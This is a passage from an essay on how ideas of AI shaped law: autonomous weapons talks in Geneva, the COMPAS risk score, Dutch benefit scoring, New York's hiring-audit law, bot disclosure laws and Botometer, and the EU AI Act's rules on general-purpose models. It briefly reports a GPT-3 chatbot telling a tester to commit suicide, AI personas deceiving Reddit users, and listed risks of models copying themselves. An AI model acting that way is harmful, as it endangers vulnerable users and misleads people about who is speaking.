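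Humlum and Vestergaard, however, found no clear effect of chatbots on pay or hours in Denmark. Both studies use data from before the much more capable agents of 2026, so they may understate the effect on offices today.

The Parliament's focus on robots may not explain its forecast, because people who thought carefully about software made a similar one. In 2013, Frey and Osborne at the University of Oxford estimated which American jobs computers could take over, considering machine learning as well as robots. They put much office and administrative work at high risk, and concluded that jobs with low pay and low educational requirements were generally the most exposed. Frey and Osborne were mistaken because they underestimated what software would be able to do, not because they assumed that AI needed a body.

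### Killer robots in Geneva

The Parliament's resolution dealt only with civilian robots, and its model licence forbade users to turn them into weapons. Diplomats were discussing military robots in separate talks. In 2013 a coalition of activists launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and a United Nations investigator reported on machines that could kill without a human decision. The same year, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, agreed to hold expert meetings on autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The meetings began in 2014, and a formal group of governmental experts later took over.

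Blanchard and Bruun (2025) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that the 2013 investigator's report seldom mentioned AI and concentrated on advances in robotics. At the time, governments were using more drones for targeted killings, and the concern was that such killings would soon need no human operator.

Armies have since adopted another kind of AI, which recommends targets to people. According to Opinio Juris' *Do AI Decision Support Systems ‘Support’ Humans in Military Decision-Making* (2024), Ukrainian gunners use programs nicknamed "artillery Uber", which combine radar data and drone footage to show them where Russian forces are. Israel has used systems called Gospel and Lavender to help generate targets in Gaza. *The Case for AI-Based Decision Support Systems Oversight* (Liu, 2024) counts at least eight such systems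 that the Israeli military allegedly used there.

Critics say the long debate about autonomous weapons drew attention away from software that helps militaries select targets. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, published one version of this argument on its law blog. *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (2024) partly attributes the focus on autonomous weapons to the Geneva talks, and calls the hasty use of AI to select targets "even more worrisome" than its use to gather intelligence.

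Autonomous weapons and targeting software can both mistake a bus full of civilians for a troop transport. An autonomous weapon may attack the bus at once. Targeting software passes the mistake to an officer, who can catch it but may also approve the target after a few seconds because the computer is usually right. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias. Because a person formally makes the decision, the software can seem to meet the demand for human control even when that person has hardly checked anything.

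### The wording of the draft rules

The critics are right that the talks leave out software that only recommends targets. The experts' December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks, and this software does not engage targets.

Yet the definition covers weapons with or without AI, and they need not resemble robots. Some specialists count landmines as autonomous weapons. The drafters also told states to reduce automation bias, but only for the weapons that the text covers.

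At the final expert session in September 2026, the chair said that a system's capability would decide whether it was covered, and that the group had rejected proposals based on what its designers intended it for. An automatic United Nations transcript also records an exception for specific groups of targets that military personnel "have themselves determined", such as a particular formation. Targeting software could make that exception hard to apply. If a program suggests a column of trucks, an officer approves it, and a drone then hunts the trucks down by itself, the chair's explanation does not settle whether the officer has determined the targets.

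One reply to the critics is that a treaty on autonomous weapons is the wrong place to regulate targeting software. Blanchard and Bruun give reasons on both sides. The two technologies raise many of the same questions about human judgement, and diplomats have spent a decade learning about them. But armies also use decision software to manage supplies and forecast conflicts, so talks that covered all of it might become superficial. The Geneva group has stayed neutral about which technologies a weapon uses, so it might miss problems specific to AI, such as the mass surveillance that supplies targeting software with data. Its mandate is also limited to autonomous weapons.

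*AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, a paper by the British campaign group Article 36, suggests that even some critics accept this division. The group wants states to stop basing target recommendations on AI until there are rules for it. It still supports a treaty on autonomous weapons and wants these rules in addition to it.

Existing law also applies to an officer who acts on a computer's advice, and it requires precautions to protect civilians. However, it is unclear how far an officer may rely on the software.

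Targeting software meets the first two parts of the test for a blind spot, at least from 2024, when critics were stating the risk and the text could still be changed. The third part is harder to judge. Drafters could easily have added "recommend" to the definition, but they would have needed a new mandate and the agreement of every member state. The picture of AI as a robot may explain why the talks began with weapons that fire by themselves, but the mandate and the consensus rule better explain why the talks have not expanded since.

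### Where the talks stand

Governments have not agreed on a treaty even for killer robots, despite how vivid the idea is. Fortune (2021) reported that a conference that year ended with an agreement only to keep talking, after the United States, Russia, Britain, India and Israel, among others, opposed binding limits. By September 2026, 76 states supported negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). They included 70 of the 128 members of the existing treaty under which the talks are held, which is a majority, but the talks require consensus.

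The draft rules also contained no ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which are what the phrase "killer robot" most readily brings to mind. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) objected to this omission in August and proposed adding a ban. It also proposed limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus that soldiers have borrowed may be a lawful target in the morning and full of civilians by the afternoon, whereas a tank is military equipment whenever it is targeted.

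The ICRC had also called the requirements for predictable and reliable weapons essential. Within weeks, states removed the references to predictability, reliability, design, development and ethics. Human Rights Watch blamed Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text.

The review conference in November ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *You cannot hold a machine accountable* that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and that the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Countries that wanted firmer rules, including Austria, Brazil and Ireland, softened their demands in the final hours for fear of leaving with nothing. Members agreed to "elaborate" an instrument, which could be binding or optional, and the experts are to report back in 2028.

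Governments that refuse binding rules for weapons that fire by themselves would be unlikely to accept such rules for software that recommends targets to soldiers. If diplomats had had a more accurate picture of military AI, a second set of talks might have started sooner, but it would probably have met the same opposition.

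## Laws on algorithms and social bots, 2016 to 2021

While the European Parliament was debating kill switches and "electronic person" status for robots, Americans were worrying about software. In May 2016 journalists showed that a program used in criminal courts made different mistakes about Black and white defendants. After that autumn's presidential election, many people were convinced that fake accounts had influenced voters. Legislators responded to both concerns within about two years.

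### A risk score in Florida

ProPublica's *Machine Bias* examined COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Reporters obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) reports that the program's predictions about reoffending of any kind were right 61% of the time. Only 20% of the people it predicted would commit a violent crime did so.

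The mistakes also differed by race. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 48% of white defendants as lower risk, compared with 28% of Black defendants.

Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a high score meant much the same for people of any race, since about six in ten who received one reoffended. Both sides' figures were correct. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people in one group will reoffend, and 300 of 1,000 in another. A program flags 60% of the reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group reoffend. In the first group it flags 500 people, 200 of them wrongly, which is 40% of those who would not reoffend. In the second it flags 300 people, 120 of them wrongly, which is 17%. Researchers soon proved that no score can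 avoid this kind of conflict unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect.

*ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the reporters had kept too many reoffenders in their data, which raised the overall reoffending rate they calculated from about 36% to 45%. Correcting the mistake barely changed the error rates the story relied on.

The investigation sped up research on unfair software because it had a simple message and public data, according to the course notes *Bias and Fairness in Automated Decision Systems*. It also opened with an example that was easy to retell, in which a Black teenager with a minor record got a high score and a white man with convictions for armed robbery got a low one. Two years later, only the white man had reoffended. In 2014, the US attorney general had warned about risk scores in general terms and asked for a study, which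 the federal sentencing commission never started.

Governments kept using risk scores after ProPublica's story. According to Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system*, a bill in Congress when the story appeared would have required the scores in federal prisons. That bill failed, but in December 2018 Congress passed a law with a similar requirement.

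### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

A scandal in the Netherlands made biased decisions a European concern too. Over more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. From 2013 it used a machine-learning program to score applications for risk, based partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials examined the highest-scoring applications but could not see why they had scored high. Many families had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

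The biased algorithm that people often blame explains only part of this case. Tax officials demanded the whole benefit back even for small errors, and until 2019 the country's highest administrative court agreed that the law required this. A fairer program would have selected different parents, but they would have faced the same ruinous demands. Officials had also pursued many families through ordinary fraud investigations that did not use the program.

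Australia's Robodebt scheme involved even less AI. It calculated welfare debts by spreading a person's annual income evenly over the year, so people with irregular work appeared to have been overpaid. A law about automated decisions would cover that calculation, but a law about machine learning wouldn't.

### New York City looks for its algorithms

In August 2017 James Vacca, a member of New York's city council, proposed that city agencies publish the source code of software they used to target services, penalties or policing. Officials and companies objected, citing security and trade secrets, and the council instead set up a task force to study the matter. The council's 2018 law defined automated decision systems as "computerized implementations of algorithms" that are "used to make or assist in making decisions", whether or not they involve AI.

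One agency feared that this definition would include spreadsheets. The task force also had no power to demand a list of the systems agencies were using. Two of its members told the council in April 2019 that they could not do their work without real examples. The final report that November contained general recommendations but no list. In 2022 the council passed a separate law that requires agencies to report their algorithmic tools every year.

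### A hiring law that few employers seemed to follow

The council's next attempt, Local Law 144 of 2021, was narrower. It covers hiring software that produces "simplified output", such as a score or recommendation, to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" about candidates. An employer that uses such software must tell candidates, pay for an independent bias audit each year and publish a summary of the results.

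The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If the tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. The employer has to publish this ratio but does not have to reach any particular score.

City regulators then narrowed the law further. Under their rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. Employers decide for themselves whether their use of a tool meets these criteria.

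Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), had 155 students search for the required documents from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. This does not prove that the other employers broke the law, because an employer might not use such software or might have decided that the law does not cover its software. Outsiders cannot tell these cases from violations, which is a serious flaw in a law meant to inform the public.

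The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city had received only two complaints in the two years after enforcement began in July 2023. City officials had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. Applicants may well have complained so rarely because they seldom know that software rejected them.

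### The Algorithmic Accountability bills

In April 2019, Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act in Congress, citing reports that Amazon had scrapped a recruiting tool that was biased against women. The bill covered any computational process that "makes a decision or facilitates human decision making" affecting consumers. It would have required large companies and data brokers to assess their riskier systems for accuracy, fairness, bias, privacy and security.

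The sponsors rewrote the bill in 2022 around "critical decisions", such as those about jobs, housing, credit, education and health care. They also extended it to companies that build decision systems for others to use. Congress did not pass that version or the ones the sponsors introduced in 2023 and 2025.

### One system, one purpose, one decision

These laws and bills were right to deal with harm that was already happening and to use definitions that mostly covered simple statistics as well as machine learning.

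These laws were also written on the assumption that a system has one purpose and makes one decision at a time about one person. The EU's list of high-risk uses rests on much the same assumption, which suits COMPAS well but a general-purpose model badly. Suppose a recruiter pastes twenty CVs into a chatbot and asks for the best five. New York's definition could cover the answer, because it is a recommendation. But an auditor would struggle to decide what to test, because another recruiter may word the request differently and get a different five. The first recruiter can also say that the chatbot was only one factor.

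In August 2021, four months before the hiring bill became law, Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University warned of a related problem in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. They wrote that the flaws of one general-purpose model could pass into every product built on it. Still, the hiring law does not clearly exclude such models, and it is hard to see what a city council could have written to regulate their makers. The omission therefore probably does not meet the test for a blind spot.

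New York City's hiring law left out the software that distributes job advertisements, although the risk of bias was public. In 2019 Ali and colleagues paid Facebook to show job advertisements without targeting them by race or sex. Facebook's software showed those for lumber jobs to an audience that was 90% male, and those for supermarket cashiers to one that was 85% female. New York's law protects people who have applied for a job, so it does nothing for a woman who never saw the advertisement. The council could have included this software, but it may have thought of bias as something that occurs in decisions about people, and nobody makes a decision about a woman who never applies. It may also have thought of advertising as a separate subject.

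The audits also omit age and disability, although campaigners had asked for broader protection. That omission also seems to pass the test, but the picture of AI does not explain it, because someone who imagines a biased hiring program can just as easily imagine it rejecting an older applicant.

### How an election led to bot laws

The idea of what a social bot is came from politics. After the 2016 US election, researchers estimated that bots had posted 19% of the tweets about it. In January 2018 Twitter reported that 50,258 automated accounts linked to Russia, or 0.016% of all its accounts, had posted about the election. It had also found 3,814 accounts connected to the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg that paid people to pose as Americans online.

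California passed a law on bots in September 2018. According to *No Bots About It* (Anscombe, Sheridan and Brooks, 2018), legislators wrote it partly to prevent election interference of this kind. The law, *Senate Bill No. 1001* (California Legislature, 2018), defines a bot as an "automated online account" for which "all or substantially all of the actions or posts" are "not the result of a person". *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (Akin Gump, 2019) gives a spam Twitter account as an example. Using an undisclosed bot is illegal only if the user intends to mislead people about what it is, in order to deceive them about the content of its messages and so sell them something or influence a vote in an election.

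An earlier, broader version of the bill would have required platforms to investigate reports of undisclosed bots. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, objected that people accused of being bots might have to give up their anonymity to prove otherwise. Legislators removed the requirement. The final law still defines an "online platform" as having at least ten million monthly American users, but it imposes no duties on such platforms.

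Germany's sixteen states put a labelling rule into their Media State Treaty, which took effect in November 2020. The rule covers content that a computer program creates and sends automatically on a social network, if the account looks like one meant for a human user. It also covers prepared messages that a program sends. The drafters chose not to ban social bots because the bots can have legitimate uses.

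| | California | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| What the rule covers | Accounts that are wholly or almost wholly automated | Automated posts from accounts that look human |
| Where | Public websites and apps | Social networks |
| For what purpose | Selling something or influencing an election vote | Any |
| Must the user intend to deceive? | Yes | No |
| Who is responsible | The bot's user | The bot's user and the network |

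Neither rule covered the people in St Petersburg. The omission easily meets the first two parts of the blind-spot test, because American prosecutors had charged thirteen Russians over that operation in February 2018. The third part is more doubtful. A law against false identities would have covered paid impostors, but it would also have threatened people who use a false name for good reasons, and American courts protect anonymous political speech. Even so, the belief that foreign influence came from bots probably made labelling bots seem more useful than it was.

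### Were there really so many bots?

Many of the estimates that caused alarm came from Botometer, a program developed at Indiana University. It compares a Twitter account with others that people have labelled as human or bot, and gives the account a score from 0 to 1. Researchers then choose a threshold and count every account above it as a bot.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested Botometer for three months on 4,134 accounts. Most were obviously human or obviously bots, such as those of politicians and openly declared bots. The chance that a random bot would score higher than a random human was 0.93 for American politicians and mostly English-language bots, where guessing would give 0.5. It fell to 0.77 for German politicians and the same bots. For German politicians and German bots it was 0.76, though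 the sample included only 27 German bots.

Botometer did worse in other tests. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (Gallwitz and Kreil, 2022) reports that in April 2018 it rated 47% of the members of Congress on Twitter as bots at the usual threshold. A year later the figure was 0.4%, perhaps because Botometer's makers had added those accounts to its training data. It still misclassified 12% of Nobel laureates and 36% of the staff of a German news agency as bots. It also misclassified 61% of the bots in one public collection as humans.

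Even a fairly good detector gives bad counts when bots are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 accounts are bots, and the program catches 80% of bots but also flags 10% of humans. It flags 80 bots and 990 people, so a researcher reports that about 11% of the accounts are bots when the true figure is 1%. Gallwitz and Kreil argue that the method is circular, since choosing a threshold amounts to assuming how common bots are. A researcher can in principle correct the count:

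$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{flagged share} - f}{t - f}$$

Here $t$ is the share of bots that the program catches and $f$ is the share of humans it flags. In the example, (10.7% − 10%) ÷ (80% − 10%) gives the right answer, 1%. But if the researcher thinks $f$ is 9% instead of 10%, the answer rises to 2.4%. Nobody knew the error rates on ordinary Twitter users that precisely.

Gallwitz and Kreil also repeated a study that found 9.9% of the followers of German parties were bots in 2017. Using the same threshold in 2019, they got 51.8%, or 270,572 accounts. They examined 109 of these, spread evenly down the list, and found no social bots.

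*Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022) quotes Botometer's makers defending it as popular and "extensively validated in the field". That validation consists largely of other researchers using the tool, which doesn't show that its results were right. *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media* cites a near-perfect score of 0.99 for the fourth version, on the same measure that Rauchfleisch and Kaiser used, but in experimental conditions. A better defence is that the makers discouraged researchers from treating every account that scored above an arbitrary threshold as a bot, though many studies did so anyway.

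The critics were right that the counts were unreliable, but they went too far in dismissing social bots. *Stellungnahme zum Themenkomplex „Social Bots“* (Gallwitz, 2020), a statement to a German parliamentary inquiry, called social bots a conspiracy theory and compared labelling them to regulating how people keep yetis. Gallwitz also accepted that Twitter had many fake commercial accounts, probably often automated. Finding no bots among 109 accounts is still compatible with up to about 2.7% of the flagged accounts, or more than 7,000, being bots. The evidence supports the view that political bots were much rarer than the headlines suggested, but it doesn't show that there were none.

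### Did anyone foresee fluent bots?

In February 2020, Gallwitz told the inquiry that a chatbot capable of a sensible political discussion was far from reality. A few months later, OpenAI released GPT-3, a model that could write convincing short articles. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which Brundage and colleagues published in February 2018, had already warned of automated disinformation tailored to each reader. In 2019, OpenAI at first withheld its full GPT-2 model, partly because people might use it to automate fake or abusive posts. Later that year, the student Max Weiss used GPT-2 to submit about a thousand comments on a health policy to a US government website, and people asked to pick out the machine-written ones did no better than chance.

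So legislators in both places could have known about the risk, and both definitions cover an automated account however well written its posts are. But neither rule clearly covers a person who pastes machine-written text into an account by hand. German legislators could have required a label on machine-written text however it was posted, but they would then have had to decide whether to require it for translations and text with machine-corrected grammar.

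Although California's law was written with Russian Twitter accounts in mind, its broad wording also covers later chatbots, at least those used in sales. The law firm Proskauer read it in 2019 as covering virtual assistants as well as social media accounts. Sampson and Van Eecke say in *California's Bolstering Online Transparency Act targets bot disclosures in elections and transactions* that lawyers have generally taken it to include any customer-service bot.

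The limits on intent and purpose matter more. A companion chatbot that claims to be human to keep a lonely user talking breaks the law only if the deception is meant to sell something or influence a vote. Weiss's comments would probably have been legal too, since they concerned a government decision and not an election. The limits may reflect a failure to foresee such chatbots, but concern for free speech is a better explanation, since the earlier bill had broader wording. California passed a separate law on companion chatbots in 2025.

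No authority appears to have brought a public case under either bot rule. California's law gives individuals no right to sue, though Mondaq's *California’s New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* says they might try the state's unfair competition law. In Germany, media regulators can order users to stop breaking the rule, but they first have to find an automated account that looks human, and the dispute over Botometer shows how hard that is. Gallwitz also pointed out that people who set out to deceive are unlikely to label their bots.

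The rules have also changed little. A 2025 bill in California proposed a broader duty to disclose bots, but Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2026) lists only the original act in the history of the law's main section. The *Synopse mit Blick auf mögliche medienrechtliche Anpassungen*, a set of draft amendments from the German states' Rundfunkkommission dated June 2025, would not change the labelling rule. That October, the Rundfunkkommission (2025) was still considering whether AI services fit an existing category in the treaty or need a new one.

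### Networks of AI personas

The social bots that people feared in 2016 have since become much easier to build. In 2023 Yang and Menczer, who helped develop Botometer, found 1,140 Twitter accounts that seemed to use ChatGPT to write posts promoting suspicious websites. They could identify the accounts because some of the posts were refusals from ChatGPT, published by accident, which begin with phrases such as "as an AI language model". A more careful operator would have deleted the refusals, and existing detection software could not reliably distinguish the accounts from those run by humans.

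In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, January 2026), Schroeder and colleagues warn that one operator could in future run thousands of AI personas, each with its own history and memory. The personas would join online communities and adjust what they write to the replies they get. Together they could make a fringe opinion look common. The article does not measure how many such networks exist. But in simulations by Orlando and colleagues (2025), AI agents promoting a cause coordinated their posts almost as well when they knew only who their teammates were as when they planned together.

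Over several months, a team from the University of Zurich posted more than a thousand AI-written comments in a Reddit debating forum whose members had not agreed to take part in an experiment. The AI personas included a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. The team told the forum's moderators only in 2025, after the experiment. California's law would not have applied, because the comments were not meant to sell anything or win votes. The German rule might not have applied either, because the researchers said they had checked each comment before posting it.

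Both rules also treat each account separately, as if deception involved only one machine and one reader. A network of personas can mislead readers about how many people hold a view, even when every comment is mild and true. Detecting this requires data from the platforms, because investigators have to compare the timing and content of posts across many accounts. *Newsletter Informationsintermediaere Vol. 19*, from Landesanstalt für Medien NRW, summarises a study by Hickey and colleagues that found no reduction in inauthentic activity on Twitter after Elon Musk bought it in 2022. The company ended free access to its data in 2023, and Botometer can no longer score new activity there.

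## The EU AI Act, drafted before ChatGPT and finished after it

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a natural experiment on whether ideas of what AI is shape the law. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, when European officials worried mostly about software that scored people or recognised their faces. ChatGPT came out nineteen months later, while member governments and the European Parliament were still rewriting the text, which they finished in 2024. If lawmakers regulate only the AI that the public has in mind, the drafts from before November 2022 should contain no rules for models like the one behind ChatGPT.

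Comparing the Act before and after ChatGPT's release can't isolate what the chatbot changed, because we can't observe how the Act would have developed without it. But the governments dated their drafts, which makes it unusually easy to trace who had thought of what, and when.

### Software with a purpose

The Commission's definition was broad. According to Stanford HAI's *The European Commission’s Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), it covered software that used at least one of a list of techniques and could, for objectives set by people, generate "content, predictions, recommendations, or decisions". The list included machine learning, older logic-based methods such as expert systems, and statistical approaches, which much ordinary software uses. The wording resembled the OECD's 2019 definition, but the Commission added "content", so programs that write text or make pictures counted as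 AI from the start.

The draft based companies' duties on how risky a system's use was. It banned a few practices, such as governments scoring citizens on their behaviour, and listed high-risk uses, including hiring, marking exams, judging creditworthiness and several kinds of policing. For these uses, companies would have to manage risks, check their data and keep records. Inside Global Tech's *European Commission Proposes New Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2021) put the cost of compliance at around 10% of a high-risk system's value, so companies had good reason to keep their systems off the list. For chatbots and deepfakes the draft mainly required disclosure, and it imposed no new duties on most other AI. This is why Schuett called the term "AI" in the proposal an empty shell.

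A system's place in this scheme depended on its "intended purpose", the use its maker had in mind. *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, uses two image-recognition systems to illustrate the difficulty. One looks for skin cancer and the other for potholes, and each has an obvious purpose. A system that can do both has two purposes, and a language model may have hundreds, most of which its maker never considered. Boine and Rolnick's *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (2023) compares regulating such systems under the Act to fitting a square peg into a round hole.

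Suppose a small firm in Lyon had used OpenAI's GPT-3 to rank job applicants. Under the 2021 draft, the firm would have had all the duties that come with hiring software, including checking training data it had never seen. OpenAI, which had the data, would have had none of these duties unless it offered the model for hiring.

The April 2021 draft put no duties on the makers of language models as such. This seems to have been a blind spot, because researchers had already shown that GPT-3 associated Muslims with violence and that language models could reveal personal data from their training. Later drafts also showed that other wording was feasible. The idea of AI as software with one job probably contributed to the omission. So did legal habit, because the Commission had modelled the Act on EU product-safety law, which governs products such as lifts and toys, which have set uses.

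### What governments wrote before ChatGPT

Lee and Chaudhry note in *Obligations for general-purpose AI models* that few people other than AI experts had heard of general-purpose AI when the Commission published its proposal. That was true of the public, but some of the officials who rewrote the draft soon heard of it.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, shares the job of passing EU laws with the Parliament. A different country chairs it every six months and prepares the drafts. In November 2021, after 18 governments had sent written comments, Slovenia, then the chair, circulated the Council's *Presidency compromise text* (2021). A new article exempted "general purpose AI systems". Because they had no intended purpose, releasing one would "not trigger any of the requirements" of the Act. Anyone who then gave the system a high-risk purpose would be responsible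 for it. The draft also used the phrase "generative AI systems" and gave text, video and images as examples of their output.

So a year before ChatGPT, officials had considered such systems and deliberately left them out.

France took over the chair in January 2022 and reversed the decision. Its draft of 13 May, the Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022), applied several of the high-risk rules directly to any general-purpose system that people might use for a high-risk purpose. Makers would have to manage risks, check training data, document the system and meet standards of accuracy and security. The draft exempted small and medium-sized companies, as well as any company that in good faith excluded every high-risk use in its instructions. A company that learned of widespread misuse would have to act against it.

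Campaigners wanted more regulation. In its May 2022 paper, the Future of Life Institute proposed that an outside body check every general-purpose system before its release. It also warned that a chatbot built on GPT-3 had told someone to commit suicide, though that person was a tester at a health company posing as a patient in 2020. In October 2022 ten civil society groups asked for binding duties on the makers of these systems, according to Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022). Companies lobbied too. *Time* magazine later revealed that OpenAI had sent EU officials a paper in September 2022 arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system.

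The Czech Republic, which held the Council presidency next, kept the French principle but postponed the details. Under the Council of the EU's *Third Presidency compromise text* (2022) of 23 September, the Commission would decide later how the high-risk rules should apply to general-purpose systems, after studying the likely effects. The final version reached governments in mid-November. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2022) gives 18 November as the date for their ambassadors to endorse it, and Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* reports that they did. OpenAI released ChatGPT twelve days later. According to Open Future's *The Council adopts common position on the AI Act*, ministers formally adopted the text on 6 December, with the provisions on general-purpose AI unchanged since September.

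The member governments had debated general-purpose AI for a year and agreed to cover it before most of their voters had used a chatbot that could write an essay. This is strong evidence against the view that lawmakers regulate only the AI the public has in mind.

The French and Czech drafts treated a general-purpose system mainly as a component that another company might build into something risky. Their examples of what it could do included translation, speech recognition and answering questions. They dealt much less with products that millions of people would use directly, or with dangers from the model's own abilities.

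### What changed after ChatGPT

ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, write that this popularity surprised EU legislators and that the version the Parliament adopted on 14 June 2023 was the first to take full account of the new technology. But some members had worked on the subject earlier. Axel Voss, a German conservative, had suggested covering general-purpose systems by the time the Future of Life Institute published its paper in May 2022.

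The Parliament's text put duties on "foundation models", the large models on which companies build other products. The duties applied however the models were later used, and the text set them out in the law itself instead of leaving them to the Commission. Voss's adviser Kai Zenner explained that the aim was to catch problems such as bias early in development, before they spread to other products.

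In autumn 2023 several governments resisted the Parliament's approach, and three of them, France, Germany and Italy, proposed that makers of foundation models should follow codes of conduct. France and Germany each had a promising AI company, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, and both companies had argued against strict rules for models. Germany had supported the Council's text as a whole five days before ChatGPT's release, although the Council of the EU's *Statement by Germany* (2022) also asked for improvements without naming them. Germany may already have had doubts about the rules on general-purpose AI, and its support was easy to give because the text left the difficult decisions for later. By late 2023 everyone could picture the technology, but Germany wanted only codes of conduct for the companies that made it, and commercial interests explain that position better than any idea of what AI is.

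The Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), a note sent to ambassadors on 28 November, proposed a compromise with "only very limited obligations". Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after a session that lasted 36 hours, according to Gstrein and colleagues. Under the final Act, makers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, follow a policy on copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack.

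### Ten to the twenty-fifth

A model counts as having systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this when training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A common approximation for language models is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $C$ is the number of operations, $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and $D$ is the number of word fragments in the training text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion fragments, so its total was about $3 \times 10^{23}$, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. The model that campaigners had complained about in 2021 would not have faced the strictest rules. The one behind the first version of ChatGPT probably wouldn't have either, though OpenAI has never published its size.

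The note of 28 November put the training threshold at $10^{26}$ operations, the same figure as in President Biden's executive order of the month before. Eight days later, the draft *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023) lowered it to $10^{25}$. The rule is easy to apply because a company can calculate its total before training ends, but better methods keep producing equally capable models with less computing. Negotiators expected this, so they let the Commission change the threshold and designate models that fall below it. In July 2025 the Commission added a guideline with a lower threshold, under which a model that can generate text, or images or video from text, normally counts as general-purpose above $10^{23}$ operations, a level GPT-3 narrowly exceeds.

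The same December draft listed the risks that negotiators had in mind, including a model's degree of autonomy, its access to tools, its ability to interfere with infrastructure, and models "making copies of themselves". In 2023 the public mostly encountered AI as chatbots, which don't obviously raise these worries. The draft attributed the list to "international approaches", and much of it closely follows a code of conduct that the G7 countries had published that October. ChatGPT may well have created the political pressure for a chapter on models, but specialists seem to have supplied much of its content.

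The main weakness of the natural experiment is that any of several other events that year could have pushed negotiators towards stricter rules for the largest models. GPT-4, the statement on extinction and the British summit all came between the release of ChatGPT and the December deal.

### A definition that shrank

The Act's definition of AI narrowed while the Act itself expanded to cover the makers of large models. Slovenia's draft aimed to exclude "more traditional software systems". *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act* (Pingen, 2023) reports that by December 2022 the Council's definition covered only machine learning and logic- or knowledge-based approaches.

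The final Act dropped the draft's list of techniques and largely adopted the OECD's definition, as revised in November 2023. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Those outputs include content, which the OECD's 2019 version had left out, and the system's objectives can be "explicit or implicit". The 2019 version had required objectives defined by people, which was an awkward fit for a chatbot that learned its behavior from billions of sentences.

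The scope of the definition then depends largely on the word "infers". The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the definition exclude basic data processing, simple predictions such as an average of past sales, and chess programs that rely on hand-written rules of thumb. More controversially, they also exclude systems that speed up or approximate established optimisation methods "such as linear or logistic regression". Logistic regression is a standard way to estimate a probability from facts about a person, such as the probability that a borrower will default. The Czech draft of September 2022 had listed it as an example of machine learning.

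The guidelines leave some doubt about whether a simple risk score counts as AI. The system that produced British exam grades in 2020 used decades-old statistical methods. It would clearly have counted as AI under the 2021 draft but might not under the final Act. Governments deliberately narrowed the definition because they thought the original would cover too much ordinary software.

### New deadlines and a new ban

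The high-risk rules, which were the main part of the 2021 draft, still don't apply. They were due in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as hiring, education and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules for general-purpose models, which were not in the original draft, have applied since August 2025.

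The Commission said the rules on biased software had to wait because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late. Companies had also complained about the cost. But model makers had a code of practice to follow by July 2025, so their rules could start.

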